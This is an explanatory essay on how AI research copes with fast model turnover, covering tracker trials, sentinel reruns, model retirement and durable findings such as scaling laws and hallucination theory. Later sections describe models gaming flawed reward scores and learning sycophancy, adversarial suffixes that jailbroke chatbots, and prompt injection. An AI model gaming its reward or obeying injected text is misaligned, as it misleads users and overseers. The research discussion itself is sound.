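Suppose researchers give one group a companion chatbot for a year, and the company replaces the model after six months. Critics can fairly object that the result will average over two models, and that nobody will know which one caused any effect.

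In some cases this objection is decisive. Suppose the researchers measure loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbot users become six points lonelier than the comparison group during six months with the old model, and the difference stays the same during the next six months with the new one. The average increase is three points per half-year, which describes neither model. Someone who wanted to know whether the new model is safe would learn almost nothing from that average, and a developer that had repaired the fault could reasonably complain about it.

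If researchers measured loneliness every month and noted the date of the change, they would see that the increase stopped when the new model arrived. This would not prove that the new model was better, because users might have grown bored with the chatbot by then, or those it affected most might have dropped out. The six-point increase remaining from the first half of the year also makes it harder to tell how the second model would affect someone who had never used the first. Researchers can reduce these problems by planning for a version change from the start.

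Researchers can also prevent the model from changing by running the whole trial on a fixed snapshot or an open-weight model. Everyone then knows what the volunteers used, but by the end of the year few people may want to use that model. Volunteers who know that better chatbots are available may leave the trial or secretly use one, as METR's experience suggests. A frozen model also differs from ordinary use, since people who talk to a commercial chatbot for a year usually go through several versions of it.

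The better design depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A regulator investigating one model needs to hold that model fixed. A school considering giving its pupils a chatbot for a year would be buying a service that the company keeps updating, so a trial of such a service is closer to what the school would get. If the groups were assigned at random and the comparison group didn't use chatbots, the two groups still differ only in whether they had access, so the six-point difference at the end of the year is a real effect of access during that year. The school can't assume that next year's updates will have the same effect, but it would have the same uncertainty after a trial of a frozen model.

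The objection is weakest against the employment study, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues were not testing a particular model. Employers did not decide how many graduates to hire on the basis of one version of ChatGPT, and many of them will have used several products over the period. Young workers faced the effects of that mixture. A mixture of past models is a poor basis for predicting the effect of future ones, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such prediction.

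## Study designs for a technology that keeps changing

According to premise 4, no affordable change of design can make a long study worthwhile when the technology changes faster than the research. Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. In 1987 the British health economist Martin Buxton remarked that it is always too soon to evaluate a new technology rigorously "until, unfortunately, it is suddenly too late". Papers on medical technology, such as *NICE's early value assessment*, still quote the remark as Buxton's law.

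### Too early, then too late

A trial needs many patients, so hospitals may have to adopt a treatment before anyone knows whether it works. But if they wait for the evidence, they may withhold something useful. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains Buxton's law as this paradox. Keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder is the classic case of waiting too long to run trials. Surgeons took it up quickly and haphazardly, according to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* of surgical trials, and much of the profession was already convinced by the time researchers ran randomised trials.

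SAMMPRIS, a trial of stents, may have had the opposite problem. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* reports that the trial's results were negative. One explanation was that stents and surgical procedures had improved a good deal since it began. According to the same article, a randomised trial usually takes about five and a half years from first enrolment to publication, or at least seven from the grant application. But supporters of any device can blame a bad result on the old version, and only a trial of the newer stents could show whether that explanation was right in this case.

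NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their cost, now makes early, provisional assessments. These can identify strong candidates and rule out weak ones, but they are unreliable for borderline products. Companies also have a reason to set prices at the limit of what the health service will pay, so every carefully priced product is borderline.

### Following a device through its versions

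Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2000), in *Trials and fast changing technologies*, proposed "tracker studies", which start early and continue as the treatment changes. In one of their examples, a new version of a surgically fitted device replaces the old one while researchers are comparing the device with medical treatment. In a tracker trial, the researchers keep assigning patients at random and record which version each patient received. *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies* (2008) describes such trials as having a flexible protocol, no sample size fixed in advance, and repeated interim analyses, done while the trial is still running.

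Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients get a device and 100 get tablets each year, and the manufacturer improves the device every year.

| Year | Version of the device | Complications with the device | Complications with tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | Third | 9 | 15 |
| Total | | 43 | 46 |

Going by the totals, the device appears to make no difference, but going by the yearly figures, it seems to have started out worse than tablets and become better. Results with tablets stayed steady, so it is unlikely that patients were simply getting healthier.

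However, a difference of 9 against 15 among 200 patients could easily be due to chance, and so could the other differences. Each new version divides the patients into smaller groups, so a device that changes every few months would leave too few patients to judge any one version. Repeated checks also raise the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If researchers check five times and stop at the first result that passes the usual 5 percent significance test, that chance rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, unless they use a stricter test. The surgeons may also have improved with practice, in which case the third version accounts for less of the improvement than the table suggests.

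During the pandemic, an American programme for developing Covid tests used a related design. *The RADx Tech Clinical Studies Core* describes a permanent trial that a new test could enter at any time. Each test left the trial once enough people had tried it, or earlier if interim results were poor. All tests shared a master protocol, so the organisers did not have to design a new study for each one.

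Researchers could run a similar trial of medical chatbots, adding new models as companies release them. It would suit the Oxford trial's scenarios, because each volunteer produces a result in one session. It would work badly for an effect that takes two years to appear, since most models would be obsolete before the trial produced results for them. Both designs need a comparison group that stays in place, which METR could not maintain in its second trial of programmers.

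### Testing the idea behind the software

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) covers apps and websites that help people change their behaviour, for instance to exercise more or cope with depression. Trial methods come largely from drug research, where the drug stays the same throughout the trial. Researchers who treat an app like a drug have to freeze it, including any faults users find in the first week. If they fix the faults and report the changes, readers will ask what exactly the trial tested.

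The proposed answer is to test a principle. Before the trial begins, the researchers write a statement of the strategy they are testing and the result they expect. They may then change the parts of the software that the statement leaves open. For MyFitnessPal, a diet and exercise app, the statement might be that setting goals, logging food and exercise, and getting feedback help people lose weight. A barcode scanner that makes logging easier fits this statement. A social network probably doesn't, because users would also get advice and feel accountable to other people. If they lost weight, nobody could tell whether the logging or the social contact had helped.

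Even a change that fits the statement can do harm. When a phone starts recording exercise automatically, users have less to type, but they may also stop noticing how little they move. A leaderboard encourages some people and discourages others, which makes an average benefit harder to detect. Small changes can also add up, so Mohr and colleagues want researchers to compare each version with both the first and the previous one. They also suggest hiding the comparison group's results from whoever decides on the changes, so that nobody can steer the trial towards a good result.

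If the principle statement specifies every screen, the researchers have frozen the app again, but if it mentions no technology, it could describe a treatment without an app. Mohr and colleagues also assume that most changes are small and infrequent and that the research team decides on them. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, its knowledge, its tone and the requests it refuses may all change at once, perhaps without notice. The researchers can't tell in advance from a principle statement whether that is harmless, so they have to test the new model.

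### Small reruns and dated claims

AI researchers can put last year's questions to a new model, whereas surgeons can't repeat a trial on the same patients with a new stent. If researchers publish their test code, anyone else can rerun it, as an outsider did with the *Nature Medicine* stress test.

Iacono recommends rerunning tests for individual claims instead of whole papers. Two claims in one paper can have the same model age but different claim currency. Suppose a study of GPT-4o in a hospital finds that it answers 68 percent of questions correctly, and that nurses stop checking its answers after a month. The model is equally old in both cases, but a new release is likely to overturn the first finding much sooner. Iacono sorts claims into four types:

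| Type of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to a new model | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, pass rates, "AI can't do this" | High | Date the claim, list newer models at acceptance, and rerun some cases if the conclusion may change |
| Behaviour of a product in use | Refusals, speed, cost | High when the product or its settings change | Report the full configuration and say which changes would call for a new test |
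| Error patterns and their causes | Kinds of mistake, effects of wording | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a score | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, ways of working | Often lower | Judge whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

The reporting scheme that goes with this has six steps:

1. State which type of claim the paper makes.
2. Publish the "Model Facts", such as the exact version, dates, prompts, tools and reasoning effort.
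3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a note on the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If a central claim is both important and likely to change, rerun a small set of cases on a successor. The researchers choose these "sentinel" cases in advance.
5. Leave the original analysis as it was, and publish the new results as a dated addition.
6. Say what would trigger the next update, and word each result as a statement about one model on one date.

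The fourth step is the most useful and the least tested. Iacono suggests choosing difficult questions, borderline cases and dangerous mistakes, because they are the most likely to change the conclusion. Such a set can't replace the full test. Suppose GPT-4o got 700 of 1,000 exam questions right, and researchers later give a newer model 50 of the 300 that GPT-4o got wrong. If the newer model answers 30 correctly, the claim that AI can't handle such questions is out of date. But the researchers can't calculate the newer model's overall score from this, because it may fail questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. The set should include some of those too. Iacono lists whether small reruns predict the results of full ones as a question for future research.

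A single rerun can also mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight models list the rules and other components in a set of prompts, repeating identical requests two to five times. The average overlap between two lists from the same model (items on both, divided by items on either) ranged from 39 to 96 percent across models. Researchers who compare one run of the old model with one run of the new could mistake this variation for progress.

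Gringras and Salahshoor offer a checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items that include the test dates, the reason for choosing a particular size of model, the tools and the number of runs. Three items form the core:

- the exact version of the model;
- whether the paper is about the best AI available, AI as people ordinarily use it, or one tier of model;
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

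A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini and presented the result as a finding about frontier models would fail the second of these. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting the core items takes about two sentences, and suggest that, before peer review, journals return any paper that omits them.

The core items leave out the date of the tests. A separate specification of the checklist has a different rule for returning papers, based on the version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. The test date should be a core item, because readers can look up when a company released a model but not when somebody tested it. The checklist covers only reporting, so it makes an expired claim easier to recognise, but somebody still has to run the new test.

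### Changing the model in a two-year tutoring trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI tutor helps pupils learn algebra. They recruit 60 schools and assign 30 at random to use the tutor for two years, while the other 30 teach as usual. The tutor gives hints but makes pupils attempt a problem before showing a solution. After ten months, the company that supplies the tutor's model replaces it.

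The principle here is that hints after a first attempt help pupils learn algebra. Before the first lesson, the researchers also choose 200 short exchanges as sentinel cases. In 100 of them the pupil asks an ordinary question, in 60 the pupil begs for the answer, and in 40 the pupil's working contains a subtle mistake. Running each case 20 times produces 4,000 replies per model.

| Part of the trial | What to do when the model changes |
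|---|---|
| The 200 sentinel cases | Rerun on both models before any school switches |
| Teachers' ratings of the tutor's replies | Repeat on a sample, without telling the teachers which model wrote which reply |
| The tutor's instructions | Adjust if the new model behaves differently |
| The two groups of schools | Leave alone |
| The algebra tests at the start and end | Leave alone |
| Lessons in the comparison schools | Leave alone |
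| Data from the first ten months | Keep, labelled with the old model |

Suppose the old model gives in to begging pupils 5 percent of the time, and the new one 40 percent. If the schools switched at once, many pupils would stop getting the treatment the trial is testing. The researchers should rewrite the tutor's instructions and rerun the cases until the rate is close to 5 percent again. If they can't, they should stay on the old model for as long as the company allows or, if the company doesn't allow it, report the first ten months as a shorter trial. If the new model gives in only 4 percent of the time and does as well on the other cases, the schools can switch, and the researchers only need to record the date of the switch.

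They should treat new features the same way. Voice input makes it easier to ask for a hint, so it fits the principle. A button that solves any problem from a photograph doesn't, and the researchers should ask the company to switch it off.

None of these reruns shows whether pupils learn more with the new model. To find out, the researchers could pick 15 of the 30 tutor schools at random and switch them a term before the other 15. That would give a fair comparison of the two models for one term, but with so few schools it would detect only a large difference. The main result would still be the effect of having this kind of tutor for two years, with one change of model.

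A journal might accept the paper a year after the last lesson, when the company has moved on to a third or fourth model. The researchers could then run the 200 cases again on the current tutor, without repeating the algebra lessons. If the tutor still withholds answers and spots mistakes, the finding probably still applies. If it doesn't, the researchers should say that their result is about tutors that make pupils try first.

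### Putting the same questions to new models

A repeated study tracks how models change over time. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for this approach in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Their project, AI Watchman, asks language models the same questions about hundreds of social and political topics every week.

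The preliminary results include changes that a single study would probably have missed. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 may have begun refusing many more requests about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, and the rate returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that these results do not prove what caused the changes. Without weekly records, researchers could not investigate them now, because they would have no way to find out what a chatbot would have answered last September.

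They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a certain request 10 percent of the time, a single attempt has a 90 percent chance of missing the refusals, whereas 20 attempts have only a 12 percent chance (0.9^20). Repeats also raise the cost. With 300 topics, 20 repeats and ten models, a weekly test needs about 3.1 million answers a year. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, that would be about $31,000 a year for one language and $310,000 for ten.

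Even if the method remains usable, its questions can go out of date. A list from 2025 won't include the candidates of 2028, so the researchers have to add topics while keeping enough old ones to continue the series. Chatbots also increasingly use information from past conversations, so the answers a blank account gets may differ from what someone sees after a year of use. Metaxa and Engler name this personalisation as one of the main difficulties.

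Institutions also have to decide how often to review evidence. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first came out in January 2025. The group published two shorter updates that October and November, one on capabilities and their implications for risk and the other on safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026. This schedule resembles Iacono's advice to update the claims that change fastest and leave the rest for later.

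Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence is much slower, with a report planned every five years for a century. The first two appeared in 2016 and 2021, and the third is due in 2026. The 2021 report came out about fourteen months before ChatGPT, so for most of the following five years the study's latest report did not cover the world's best-known AI product. The report was a poor guide to what AI could do in 2024, but it is better as a record of what experts thought before ChatGPT. The panel organised it around "standing questions", so later panels can answer the same questions and compare their answers.

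### When the old model is gone

These designs often require researchers to rerun an old model, for example to compare it with its successor or to check a surprising result. Companies can make this impossible by retiring the model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language technology for the models they used. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34 percent relied on at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, all of the closed models had been shut down. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so for many papers it is unclear which version a researcher would need to run.

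Most biomedical papers appear before the AI models they name are retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) studied the 50 models named most often in abstracts. They counted 8,931 pairs of a paper and a model, since some papers named several. In 42 percent of the pairs, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it, according to schedules that companies had announced by July 2026. Only 3 percent involved a model that had already been retired when the paper appeared. These included 57 of the 172 papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were published after Anthropic had retired it.

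These figures are fairly good news for researchers who want to rerun a study when a journal accepts their paper, though Wolfrath and colleagues treat them as a warning. Newer models usually come out before the paper does, and the old one usually remains available until some time afterwards, so the researchers can usually test both models side by side. That comparison is often no longer possible for someone who wants to check the work three years later.

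Models can also disappear much faster. Sarkar ran the prompt tests between 30 May and 11 June 2026 on models hosted by a commercial service. When Sarkar checked again on 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main ranking. It had removed them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study as specified any more.

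That is true of the study as specified, but these were open models, and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) still exist after one service stops running them. Anyone with a good graphics card can still run Gemma 3 12B, one of the four, though the larger ones need far more expensive hardware. A copy from elsewhere may differ from the one used in June, since Sarkar could not verify exactly what the service was running.

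Open weights are therefore the most complete remedy, provided that somebody stores the right files. Wolfrath and colleagues want researchers to prefer open models for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, and to archive the weights with the paper. This doesn't help a study of ChatGPT, because an open model is a different model. Access to closed models can also end for reasons other than age. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Access returned by 1 July, but a study collecting data during the suspension would have had a gap.

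Developers could solve the problem by keeping old models available to researchers. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't rerun a study on weights in a company's archive. Dong and colleagues say companies retire models because keeping many of them available costs money.

The easiest remedy is to save every answer. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs and could later check them against the correct answers without running any model. About one in five of the items that the models marked as copied from a prompt matched nothing marked in the correct answers. Sarkar could not have checked this from a table of scores. But saved answers can't explain why a run failed. A DeepSeek model returned nothing, and Sarkar suspects that the test program timed out after 60 seconds while the model was still reasoning. The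 service has since withdrawn that model, so the cause remains unknown.

Dong and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance how others can check their work after the model is retired. Researchers could publish the raw outputs, name an open model that they also tested, or say that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. The last option takes no extra work, and it at least tells readers that the saved record is the only evidence they will have.

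Retiring a model interferes more with repeating an old study than with updating it. If this year's model disappeared, the tutoring researchers could still run their 200 cases on next year's model and compare its replies with the ones they had saved. They would need the old model only if they had lost its replies, changed the cases or found a fault in the test.

### Who pays for reruns

Rerunning a study is often cheap when its question is about the model alone. At two cents a reply, the 4,000 replies in the tutoring example cost $80 per model. Human ratings cost more. If a teacher needs a minute per reply, rating all of them takes 67 hours, and rating a tenth of them takes less than seven. Tests of the best configurations, or of AI agents that work for hours on one task, can be far more expensive.

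Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to models and to require proper reporting in return. They warn that otherwise a few wealthy laboratories with close ties to industry will do most of the frontier testing, while independent academics use older models on free plans. They have not estimated how much such funding would help. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028, which should show whether the gap has narrowed, but not whether funding or the checklist narrowed it.

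Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies for cheaper research access and ask foundations and universities for shared monitoring systems. Company discounts are the quickest of these to arrange, but also the easiest to lose. Metaxa and Engler argue that social media companies have been unreliable about sharing data with researchers and that AI companies face many of the same incentives. A monitoring project that depends on a discount from the company it monitors could have to stop just when its results start to embarrass that company.

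Journals could also demand reruns at authors' expense, but Dong and colleagues object that this would penalise researchers with little money. They want reviewers who request extra experiments to explain why the paper's claim needs them, and they oppose using their own checklist as grounds for rejection. Gringras and Salahshoor, however, want editors to reject papers that lack the core items. The two positions conflict less if editors treat reporting and rerunning separately. Naming the version and the test date costs a researcher nothing, so an editor can fairly insist on it. Editors can reasonably demand a rerun only when the paper makes a claim about current AI, and an author who can't afford one can narrow the claim instead.

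Premise 4 is therefore false for most findings about what models can do, as long as the test is cheap to run and the researchers kept their cases and code. It is partly true for effects on people. If the model changes during the tutoring trial, the researchers can keep the trial interpretable for a few hundred dollars and some of the teachers' time. But to measure directly how much a school's pupils would learn in two years with the model released last month, they would have to recruit more schools and wait another two years.

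## The case for long research on fundamentals

When a company releases a new model, people who studied the old one have to find out which of their results still hold. Researchers who study principles hope to avoid this. They reject premise 2 of the futility argument, arguing that a finding about a principle carries over to successors because it isn't about any one model.

Anyone can say that about their own research, so the claim needs a test. A result is more likely to last if it has three features:

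1. It rests on a proof or a stated mechanism, so readers can see why it should hold elsewhere.
2. Its assumptions are specific enough for someone to check them on a new system.
3. It predicts something about systems that nobody has built yet.

A proof stays valid, but it doesn't apply if developers build a system that doesn't meet its assumptions. Predicting new results matters because a theory that only accounts for known ones may owe its success to hindsight.

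### A formula from 2020

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how language models improve as developers make them larger, give them more text or spend more compute (calculation) on training them. Their yardstick was the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts unseen text badly. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) recounts, they found the same kind of curve, a power law, whether size, text or compute was the bottleneck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula:

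L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the model's size, the amount of text or the compute. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and researchers fit A and α to their measurements. The exponent α is usually small, so the loss falls slowly as C grows. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes only 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about a million times as much compute.

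Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula before GPT-3 existed. That model, which OpenAI described later in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than the largest in their study, and its loss was close to what the formula predicted.

Their practical advice held up less well. Training compute is roughly six times the model's size multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Given 100 times the compute, the 2020 recipe called for a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used about as much compute. Hoffmann's team blamed the error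 partly on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The 2020 team had not adjusted it to the length of training. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers with larger compute budgets save more compute by switching to the 2022 recipe.

The power-law shape of scaling curves has lasted much longer than the advice based on them. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that standard language models still follow approximate power laws over the budgets tested, and uses them as the reference for judging diffusion models, which generate text in a different way. Trišović, who measured how quickly scientists abandon individual models, calls scaling laws the "governing equations" of language model development and describes specialising in any single model as "a depreciating investment".

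Researchers still disagree about why the formula works. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws* traces it to two statistical properties of natural language. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), networks learned to predict the next step of a random walk, a path that moves between points by chance. Power laws fit their loss almost as well as they fit the loss on language, so features specific to language can't be the whole explanation.

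So scaling laws have lasted without an agreed mechanism, but without one nobody can derive where they stop holding. They can fail on very small amounts of text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on between 25,000 and 3.2 million words, with the criteria for a good fit set beforehand. In one typical case, the power law accounted for 96.5 percent of the variation, but a simpler logarithmic curve did better once the comparison allowed for the number of constants in each formula. When the researchers left out each of the eight data sizes in turn and predicted its result from the others, at most two of the eight predictions came close. None of the main fits met those criteria, though a power law might still hold with a different training setup.

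### Training a model on a flawed score

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so a chatbot can learn to raise it without giving better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained language models to score well on a proxy reward model and checked the results against the gold score. At first both scores rose, but with further training the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

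Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the fitted curve as:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in gold reward since the start of training. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constant α reflects how much the model gains early on, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. This α is unrelated to the one in the scaling formula. With α = 2 and β = 1, the reward is 2 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 2.7 when the distance is also about 2.7. At a distance of about 7.4 it is back to zero, and further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

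In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had found very similar curves in simple mathematical settings where the reward covers only some of the things people care about. The mechanism behind the result is that when those things compete for the same resources, optimizing hard for the rewarded ones leaves too little for the others. For example, a chatbot rewarded for sounding thorough may become less concise.

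Rafailov and colleagues also found the curve in training methods that its discoverers had not tested, which learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so their experiment supports the rise and fall better than the logarithm. Some of the original work also remains unfinished. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and takes up that problem four years later.

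Newer models still pick up habits that a flawed reward encourages. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) attributes sycophancy to training on human feedback, since people tend to rate agreement highly. When Queen and Zou retested 50 findings, three had grown stronger, including the finding that models praise whatever the user likes. That fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because Queen and Zou didn't track a model during training. To trace the whole curve for a frontier model, researchers would need its reward model and copies saved at many stages, which companies rarely release.

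### Inputs designed to fool a model

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Other networks often mislabelled the altered picture too, including some trained on different photographs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mechanism the following year. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing one slightly has almost no effect, but if all of them shift slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, the effects add up.

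Ten years after the discovery, researchers ran a similar search on text. They found strings of apparent gibberish that made open-weight chatbots comply with forbidden requests when added to them. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT. Developers have since made such attacks harder. Queen and Zou classify models' susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection as weakened but still present.

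The 2013 paper did not predict all of this. Many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, such as a request to play a character who has no rules, and the arithmetic of pixels doesn't explain why those work. No one proved that later networks must have the weakness either, so researchers have to keep checking whether it persists.

Prompt injection has a simpler explanation. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An engineer can check whether a new product still works this way before anyone attacks it. If it does, the sensible precaution is to limit what the model can do after reading a stranger's text, whichever version is running.

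### Why models invent facts

The theory of hallucination (confident false statements by a model) meets the three conditions best. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a first version. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A revised version of the 2025 paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It replaced the preprint's opening example, which used DeepSeek-V3, with one that used GPT-5 and other newer models, but kept the same central inequality.

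It concerns a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to make it helpful or honest. Suppose someone turns the model into a judge of whether statements are valid, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The judge then faces a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

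V is the number of valid responses, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

If a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The judge can't tell the right date from the others, so it is wrong about half the time. Twice one half is 1, and V/E is only 0.005, so a well-calibrated model that names a date will almost always be wrong, as it would be if it picked one of 365 dates at random.

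For arbitrary facts like this, the theory also predicts that a base model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus some corrections. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a billion training examples appear once, the corrections total about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 19 percent of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the corrections exceed 90 points, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the 2023 version's bound also rules nothing out once the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one makes an extra assumption about those statements' probabilities.

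A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it is badly calibrated. Developers can move a chatbot closer to such a system after the base model has learned to predict text.

They have less reason to do so if benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. As a simple remedy, the researchers had four recent models answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two replies disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy on 4,326 factual questions fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the remedy. But when each wrong answer lost a point, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy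 is a flawed reward in the same sense as Gao's proxy, but it influences which models developers choose as well as how they train them.

The near disappearance of fabricated citations is consistent with the theory. The rate had already dropped from 55 percent with GPT-3.5 to 18 percent with GPT-4 in a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts. Published works are not usually one-off facts, because authors, publishers and other papers all mention them. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that there was no statistical reason for models to invent such references, and that different designs and training methods might fix the problem. Their prediction about systems nobody had yet built has largely come true.

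Under the theory, the fault comes from a poor model instead, as do miscounted letters. A language model reads "DEEPSEEK" in chunks of several letters, so counting the Ds is hard until it learns to spell the word out. Both findings have expired. This suggests that the cause of a fault is a better guide to how long a finding will last than whether the finding concerns abilities or preferences. A fault that comes from the model's design can vanish in the next model, but if a fact was barely in the training text, even a better model has to look it up or admit that it doesn't know.

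Some results don't fit the rule as well. Real software packages also tend to appear many times in training text, yet *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names in their answers. The best model of 2024 had invented 3.6 percent. The five included small and mid-range models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so stronger ones may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with web search still fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited.

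*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) contains the most awkward result for the theory. The researchers compared older and newer open models from three Chinese developers, without internet access. In every pair, the newer model gave more fake references per answer, mainly because it cited far more works. They suspect that the newer models had been rewarded for citing sources when they could search the web, and kept doing so when they couldn't. If that is right, this is another case of a model learning what it was rewarded for. But if errors can be put down to arbitrary facts, a poor model or a bad incentive, the theory can explain almost any outcome. It is strongest where researchers can say in advance which cause applies, as Kalai and Vempala did for references.

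### True theorems about systems nobody runs

A result can also be durable but useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of" both times. It therefore can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it will be wrong at least half the time on average. The theorem will always be true, but it has no bearing on any chatbot now on sale.

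Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has the reverse problem, because the systems it describes may never exist. One of its best-known results is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in 2016. They proved that the probabilities eventually become sensible enough that no gambler with a practical strategy could win unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. But the method is far too slow to run on a real computer, and the proof doesn't say how long the probabilities take to become that sensible.

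MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to the dangers of such AI around 2003 and made agent foundations its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a new programme that involved more engineering, which its leaders then judged to have "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time, unless governments first slowed AI development. The agent foundations team left in June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI praised the team's work but explained that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

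MIRI worried about running out of time; it did not argue that new models had made the theorems obsolete. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within nine years, and the institute had already been working on agent foundations for ten years. This is another form of premise 1. A theory meant to make a certain kind of system safe can arrive too late even if no new model ever contradicts it.

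One reader of the newsletter argued that the halt to AI development MIRI wants from governments is useful only if someone uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would drop the researchers who would. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. So they dropped the researchers partly because of the deadline and partly because they doubted that this approach was the best use of whatever time there was.

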